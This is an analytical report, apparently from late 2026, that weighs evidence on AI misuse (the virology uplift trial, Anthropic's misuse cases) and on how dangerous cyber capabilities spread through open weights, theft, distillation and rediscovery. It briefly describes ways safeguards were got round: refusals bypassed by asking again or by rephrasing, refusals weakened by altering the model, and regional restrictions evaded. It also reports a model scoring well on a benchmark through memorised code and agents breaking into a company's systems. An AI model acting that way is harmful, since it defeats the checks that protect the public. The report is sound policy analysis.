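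Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that AI's true effect lies between cutting the success rate by about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. This is useful evidence, but it deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had committed to beforehand, because they chose this analysis after the trial.

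The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. More than nine in ten participants in both groups failed, even though someone else had paid for the laboratory. But the trial could have missed a real and worrying improvement from AI, because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With the lower success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

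The benefit was small even though models had already beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because beginners often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert can. The models frequently proposed wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Yet the AI group got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so AI may help people get past the first difficulties without enabling them to finish.

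Real attackers would have to find their own equipment and materials, which the trial supplied, and join the tasks into one project, which the trial did not require. But they could also work in a team, study at home, use newer models and keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a trained team can correct mistakes that would defeat a beginner. But it is a developer's judgement of its own product. By October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's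 models, so the best experiment on the question used models that were more than a year old.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

Records of misuse at least show who has tried to cause harm with AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a collection of cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical. Nearly all involved models less capable than its Mythos class.

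One espionage group, which Anthropic linked to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Like GTG-1002, the group was already capable, and AI made it faster. It used AI agents to rewrite its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. In another operation, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

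The case of a lone French-speaking activist is a better test of whether AI supplies skill. This person used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least four websites, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic argues that a year earlier such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators. That may be right, but Anthropic does not establish what the activist could do before using Claude. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but they studied computing and one had been an intern at a security company, so their involvement is weak evidence that beginners can now do this work.

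The surveillance cases relate to the worry that governments could be the wrong hands. Anthropic found that one consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to build a monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service. It covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and the consultant removed a step that would have required a warrant before the system compiled a file on someone. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which ran on the service's own computers. In China, one operator used Claude to do work on religious leaders that would once have occupied a team of analysts. When a government needs fewer engineers and analysts for surveillance, fewer people are in a position to refuse the work or leak information about it.

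Six cases concerned conventional weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. This group and the other weapons developers already had the hardware and experience with it.

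The five biology cases involved working scientists who had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and were studying viruses, venoms and toxins. Their research might have served medicine or a weapons programme, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. In one case, filters on the better models limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, drafted an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filters did not stop it because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

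None of the five cases involved an attack or a finished biological weapon. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The evidence supports its limited conclusion that state-linked scientists want to use American models for sensitive work and will evade controls to do so.

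### What the detected cases leave out

AI companies know only about the misuse they catch among their own users. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automatic safeguards and its own investigations. That number depends on how hard the company looks, so hiring more investigators might raise it even if crime did not increase.

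The sample probably contains too many careless people, since skilled ones disguise their requests. It also leaves out people who run open-weight models on their own machines. How much is missing depends partly on how far those models trail the best hosted ones. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic found that a reseller was sending requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic could see this only because the reseller had also used Claude to write the software.

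A company also has reasons to publish some cases and not others. A report on spies shows that the company is vigilant and advertises how capable its product is. It can also support policies the company wants. Anthropic's report, for example, devotes a long section to Chinese competitors copying its models. But the same report includes admissions that reflect badly on Anthropic. In one surveillance operation, Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it complied across many sessions without any intervention. These admissions make the factual parts of the report more credible, but its estimates of uplift are still just as hard to check.

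### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion is easier to study in experiments than espionage, because researchers can have a person and a machine argue for the same thing and compare the results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people will often tell a researcher they have changed their minds when they have nothing to lose by saying so.

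AI makes propaganda easier to write, but propagandists, unlike researchers running an experiment, still have to find an audience. Anthropic described a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50. The posts circulated among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform, and Anthropic concluded that they had failed to reach or influence any real people. It linked another operation, which ran about 300 fake accounts across several platforms, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but could not confirm that the operation had gained broad public attention.

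Fraudsters can target people who are already looking for someone to talk to. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for further messages and matches. The studio hired real people for video calls, which the AI could not handle, and mixed in about one for every three AI personas.

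Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A person sending one message a minute for eight hours every day would send 6,720 in that time, so the studio would have needed about 350 such workers to match it. Romance fraud needs no rare skill, and gangs ran it long before AI by employing large numbers of people, so the uplift from AI is the labour it saves. These figures cover messages and users but not how much money the victims lost.

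### A grade for each domain

AI can help people cause harm by saving them work they already know how to do or by giving them skills they lack. The wrong-hands warning is mostly about AI supplying skills, but most of the evidence is about AI saving labour. In the table, "demonstrated" means that a trial or documented case shows the effect, "plausible" means that there is indirect evidence for it, and "unproven" means that the evidence is too weak to establish whether the effect exists.

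| Domain | AI saves labour for capable people | AI supplies skill to people who lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Demonstrated | Plausible |
| Surveillance | Demonstrated | Plausible |
| Conventional weapons | Demonstrated for software | Unproven |
| Biological weapons | Plausible | Unproven |
| Political persuasion | Demonstrated for writing | Plausible |
| Fraud | Demonstrated | Plausible |

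Cyberattacks come closest to a higher grade in the right-hand column. Zero Energy showed that a model can supply all the skill for an attack on a simulated network. A trial in which beginners attacked a realistic cyber range, some with AI and some without, could settle how much of that skill a human user can put to use, as could a well-documented attack by someone with no technical background. Even the models' own ability to attack an organisation with an alert security team is unproven.

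The best evidence that AI gives people surveillance skills they lack comes from the case of an operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to recruit informants in the Syrian dialect. Older translation software might have done part of that job, so the grade is only "plausible". Persuasion gets the same grade because the experiment compared AI with experts rather than comparing amateurs with and without AI.

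The lack of proof that AI helps people cause biological harm is little reassurance, because the one good trial was too small to rule out a doubling of beginners' chances of success and used models that companies have since replaced. The evidence doesn't support the largest claims either. Gates's remark about a billion deaths assumes an attacker who can make a pathogen and spread it, and no public trial or recorded case comes close to showing that AI has enabled anyone to do that.

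## How powerful models spread

In AISI's tests, the models that took over simulated networks ran without the safeguards that their public versions have. A criminal who wants the same ability needs an equally capable model that also lacks safeguards. How soon criminals can get one depends on how the ability spreads from the company that first develops it. The company may publish the weights, or someone may steal them. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the first one's answers, or reach the same ability through its own research. A customer can also pay for access under a false name.

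### Published weights

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced a model, GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

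The need for hardware slows the spread a little. At one byte per weight, a model with 320 billion weights needs 320 gigabytes of memory, or at least four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such chips, but anyone can rent them by the hour. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

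The refusals that developers train into open models are a weak obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal work. Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

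### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can do everything that a person who downloads an open model can do, but theft and open release differ in how many people get the weights. A spy agency that stole a model would want to keep it to itself, so theft by a state would do little to help terrorists. A leak by an employee or a customer could put the model on the open internet. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

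Model files are large, which helps a company protect them from theft. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 320-gigabyte model in about 43 minutes. If the company let its servers send out only one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 30 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit can't be too strict, because the servers also have to send answers to customers. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025.

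A thief can also bribe an employee, tamper with equipment or break into a supplier. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods of attack. RAND's researchers thought protecting a model against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Police might recover a stolen copy from a criminal, but they could never be sure it was the only one. Unlike the publication of a model, a theft may go unnoticed, even by the company that owns the model.

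### Training on a stronger model's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a technique called distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant for less than 600 dollars.

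Distillation is a legitimate technique that companies also use to make cheaper versions of their own large models, but using it to copy a rival's model usually breaks the rival's terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Developers can slow distillation by closing the accounts competitors use to collect answers, limiting the number of requests and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. Closing an account doesn't remove what a competitor's model has already learned. A copy learns only from what the answers contain, so if the original refuses to write attack code, the competitor has no examples of it to train on. This may partly explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much weaker at writing exploits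 (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) than its general performance would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation, though the developer could also have neglected cyber skills for other reasons.

### Independent rediscovery

Other laboratories may develop the same abilities without copying anything. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK's AISI had measured. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate attack that no model had finished before Mythos Preview. That count comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If Anthropic had never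 given anyone else access to Mythos Preview, several other companies would still have built models with this ability within months.

A laboratory needs chips, electricity, money and skilled researchers to repeat such a result. Governments can restrict some of these, especially chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that although developers lose control of weights they have published, export controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints. Rediscovery is about as hard to reverse as publication. A government could order a company to delete a model, but the researchers would remember how they built it, and their rivals would know it was possible.

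### Paid access under false identities

The scientists who got round Anthropic's regional restrictions used the cheapest method, paying for a hosted model and lying about who or where they were. Customers who do this get the model with its filters on, and the company can read their requests. The most dangerous versions are harder to buy. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Anthropic offers Mythos, which lacks the cyber safeguards of its public sister model, only to organisations it has vetted. An impostor would have to pass the vetting or take over a vetted organisation's account.

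False accounts are easier to cut off than any other way an ability can spread, because the customer loses access to the model once the company closes the account. But the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, which might be finished malware or a large set of answers for distillation.

### How many months open models trail

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that first reached about the same score as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between the two releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026.

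The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore be measured as four months or eight, depending on whether an open model is compared with the whole frontier or with one company's progress.

AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI's headline estimate is that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months,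 but even the upper end of that range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

AISI warned that its results apply only to hacking and cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The 4 to 7 months are therefore not a reliable countdown for biological weapons.

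Other estimates range more widely. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall. For GLM-5.2, CAISI named closed models of similar ability, which gives the lags in the table by subtraction. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to, has also estimated the lag of GLM-5.3.

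| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
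| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

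Some of the disagreement comes from how models are tested. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public tests with scores on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes lack proprietary models' ability to generalise. Anthropic sells proprietary models, but AISI's results on long attacks are consistent with his claim.

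Memorization also distorts the scores. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original program can spot a change without identifying why it is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the lag between open and closed models.

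### Falling prices

The price of a model affects how many people can use its abilities. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of running open and closed models with similar cyber skill. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, making it about 2.5 times cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, was about 45 times cheaper at $0.28.

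Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and comparing prices per token gives a different result. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost roughly 85 dollars with either Claude model, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That makes GLM-5.2 only about 1.8 times cheaper and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times cheaper. The per-token figures understate the saving from GLM-5.2 and overstate the saving from DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different tests.

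An attacker pays for results, so the price per task is usually the better guide. A cheap model that writes at great length or needs many attempts may cost more per task than an expensive one. But AISI's price per task covers only the work that both models could do reliably. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average before stalling. A run that costs half as much but stops a third of the way through is poor value for someone who needs the whole attack.

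### Testing the lag on one ability

Mythos Preview showed new cyber abilities in April 2026. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, an open model should have matched it between August and November 2026.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, averaging 22 steps. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to release by 27 July, completed it in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. If one success is enough, an open model reached this ability slightly before the window opened, but Kimi K3 fell short if it has to succeed as often as Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. By then, the best American models were averaging 28.5 steps.

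The results for writing exploits are clearer. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari reported that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either model is better. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so on this test an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general sale became free to download after less than five months. Anthropic's findings call for caution because it competes with Z.ai and has argued that such models are dangerous, but it used a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that others can run.

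GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model but not its latest one. By Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified when Baptista and Chen reported them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's success rates, probably because the benchmark also gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit.

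Researchers at Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The browser's makers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can use that time to work out what flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look, but the result is still strong evidence that the ability matters outside a benchmark.

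The broader measures are less alarming. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier, level with closed models from around February, before Mythos Preview. At that lag, an open model would match April's frontier only in October or November, six or seven months later. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

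The estimate of 4 to 7 months worked well for exploits, but an open model got through a simulated network slightly earlier than expected, in a single lucky run. It is less certain whether an open model had matched Mythos Preview across the whole range of cyber skills by the end of the window. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. For exploits, that time ended in August, and only organisations that Anthropic had admitted could use Mythos Preview to prepare.

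### The dispute over open weights

Demis Hassabis argues that nobody can recall a model after its release, so a developer who misjudges the danger cannot correct the mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control is the greater danger. If most people get their information through AI systems, he argues, the few companies that own those systems will have enormous influence over what people believe. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also favours open release. In a 2024 essay he wrote that when everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can hold small groups of wrongdoers in check.

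Hassabis is right that a release is permanent, and LeCun can accept that point. They disagree about which mistake would be worse. Open weights only partly address LeCun's worry, because the public gets a finished model but not the chips to train the next one, and the developer can stop publishing at any time. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, published its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API.

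The dispute became a political fight in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to matching American frontier models and reports appeared that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

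David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and such a government could keep its weights secret. His reply answers the accusation that he wants a ban, but not the weaker accusation that expensive safety requirements would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a small competitor. The signatories have interests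 too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. An open model also suits this work because no outside filter will block a request to analyse malicious code.

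Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, called Delangue's claim overstated. He said that a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Firefox attacks support his view. The browser's makers had already fixed the flaws, and users were exposed only because they had not yet received the updates. A better model would have helped them only if it made the updates arrive sooner.

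The research case for open models is harder to dispute. AISI spends much of its time warning about open models, yet one of its teams needs access to weights for its safety research. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. It regards government restrictions as a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. That ranking is reasonable for a model that translates documents, but much less so for one that writes working exploits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya draws a similar distinction in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It accepts that the cybersecurity concerns are credible but doubts that restrictions would keep sophisticated attackers from advanced tools, and it wants rules to depend on what a model can do rather than on openness alone.

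### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is what a new open model adds to the harm people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing open models by this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If people can already find a dangerous answer with a search engine, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

How much Kimi K3 adds to the risk depends on which models it is compared with. Four closed models could already complete The Last Ones, most of them more reliably, so the ability was not new. But the public versions of the American models have safeguards against such use, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI assigned. For a criminal, the fairer comparison is with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Kimi K3 got six steps further through the simulated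 network on average and scored 32 per cent on the exploit benchmark, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. That improvement might help a small gang more than a state with its own hackers, which would gain little from it.

The weakness of this method is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only somewhat better than the last one, and attackers would still end up with a far more capable tool. On the exploit benchmark, the best score by an open model rose from GLM-5.2's 24 per cent in June to Kimi K3's 32 per cent in July, a gain of only eight points. If Z.ai's own figure is right, GLM-5.3 then reached 54.4 per cent in August, more than double GLM-5.2's score about two months earlier.

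In December 2026 DeepSeek wrote a version of marginal risk into its own policy, which the Russian edition of Inc. magazine described in detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts models into three levels:

- A level 1 model is weaker than the best open models in the area concerned. DeepSeek may publish it after routine checks.
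- A level 2 model equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release it in stages.
- A level 3 model matches or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some abilities.

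DeepSeek has not said that it will close any particular model, and *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом*, a report in the Russian daily Kommersant, also cautions that the policy may not lead it to withhold any. The policy is still a notable change for a developer that owes much of its popularity to free downloads. All three levels are relative, though, so a DeepSeek model can drop from level 2 to level 1 if Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a stronger model, without becoming any less dangerous.

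## What the runaway-train claim asserts

DeepSeek's policy makes its caution depend on what other companies have already released. The runaway-train claim is that the whole industry works this way, with each developer continuing because the others do, even if all of them would rather slow down. But people also use the image for other ideas, and they disagree about what to do if it is accurate.

### Who has used the image

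It is unclear who first called AI a runaway train. The phrase is a stock expression for anything out of control, so several people may have applied it to AI independently. It was in use for AI by February 2023, when Duke Today published *Is the Artificial Intelligence Boom a 'Runaway Train'?*, in which Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged lawmakers to get a handle on AI quickly.

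In May 2023 Steve Wozniak and Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point without the train metaphor. Fortune reported that Wozniak told the BBC "we can't stop the technology", although he had signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* records what Hinton, whose research helped to make modern neural networks possible, told a conference just after leaving Google. He said that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to expect this to happen. He argued that in a capitalist system "you can't stop Google" from competing with Microsoft, and that competition between countries such as the United States and China made the development of AI "just inevitable".

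In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that progress in AI is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In May he used a train as the comparison and told Axios that the train would have to turn 10 degrees from its present direction, and that people had to act at once. In January 2026, according to Axios, he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

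Senator Bernie Sanders has given the fullest version of the runaway-train claim. On 29 April 2026 he held a public discussion with American and Chinese AI researchers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quoted him as saying that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He has also said that these people admit they don't understand how it works or know where it is going, according to The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026).

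### Three claims in one image

The image combines three claims about AI development: it has a momentum of its own, nobody is directing it, and there is no way to slow or stop it. Any of these could be true without the other two.

According to the claim, the momentum comes from competition and recursive self-improvement. A company that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not, and governments similarly worry about falling behind rival countries. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then repeat the process. Competition depends on people's decisions, so an agreement between competitors could weaken it. Self-improvement would need fewer human decisions as it continued and would leave less time to reach an agreement.

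"Nobody is driving" means that no person or institution decides how fast the industry goes or where it is heading. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser to President Obama, thinks everyone involved points to somebody else. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) wrote that AI executives tell the public only the government can slow them down, that the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both say the race with China prevents them from stopping anyway. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, blamed the industry, saying in September 2023 that technology companies had hampered regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens", according to Fortune (2023).

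The claim that nobody is driving the train is true in a limited sense. Amodei and Altman each decide what their own company trains, but nobody decides the pace of the industry as a whole. Nobody decides the world price of wheat either, and few people find that alarming. The lack of anyone in control is a problem only if AI development is heading somewhere dangerous, and showing that it is requires a separate argument.

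"No brakes" could mean that nobody has fitted any or that none would work. Sanders must mean that nobody has fitted any, because he wants an international treaty and a halt to new data centres. The activists who quoted him in The Progressive then described where brakes could go. The largest models need huge clusters of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them need land, permits, water and a connection to the electricity grid. A government could refuse any of these. This makes it hard to argue that no brake could work, though it doesn't show that governments would apply one, or that enough of them would do so at the same time.

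Hinton accepted that AI development has momentum but allowed that it could be restrained. He told the conference that everybody faces the same threat if AI takes over, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it".

### Will not, cannot and should not

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that nobody will stop it, that nobody can, or that nobody should. These need different evidence.

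Hinton's remark in 2023 was mostly a prediction that companies and countries would not stop developing AI, even though he thought stopping might be rational. A forecaster could put a probability on this prediction, and a lasting halt would prove it wrong.

Amodei's phrase "forces too powerful to stop" means that nobody can stop AI. One workable way to stop it would refute the claim, even if nobody ever used it. Whether the claim is true also depends on who is trying to stop AI. One company cannot stop its rivals, and one government has limited power over another. But if every government with large data centres acted together, they could stop the training of new frontier models, because training one takes months and an enormous number of chips.

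Persuasion's essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that nobody should stop AI development. Its author was replying to Andrea Miotti, who had called for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The author accepted that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but said it could also help scientists develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. Holding AI back might therefore deprive humanity of protection against viruses, asteroids and climate change. This is a reasonable point about what stopping AI could forfeit, but it doesn't address whether anyone could stop it. The point is also weaker against a ban on superintelligence than against a ban on AI, since researchers could keep using the models they have. The author still favoured government standards and independent testing for the industry.

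People often blur these meanings in everyday speech. A smoker who says he can't give up may mean that he has tried and failed, that he doesn't expect to succeed, or that he would rather not. The argument from China has the same ambiguity. In the 2025 article that quoted Amodei on the train, Axios' reporters added in their own words that China would keep racing ahead even if somebody slowed American progress. People often treat this prediction as a reason for the United States not to slow down, but they also need to show that falling behind China would be worse than whatever a faster race might cause.

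Amodei now argues for slowing AI development. In his essay of 12 September 2026 he gave the Hugging Face attack as a major reason to do so, and he has said that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months if progress kept accelerating without enough guardrails, The Straits Times reported. He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without ending it, so that safeguards can catch up. This is strictly consistent with his earlier view, because someone can think a train is impossible to stop and still want it to slow down. But forces too powerful to stop would presumably be hard to slow as well. Either he now thinks those forces are weaker than he did in 2025, or he thinks the attack gave his competitors their own reason to slow down.

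### Steer, speed up, ban or give up

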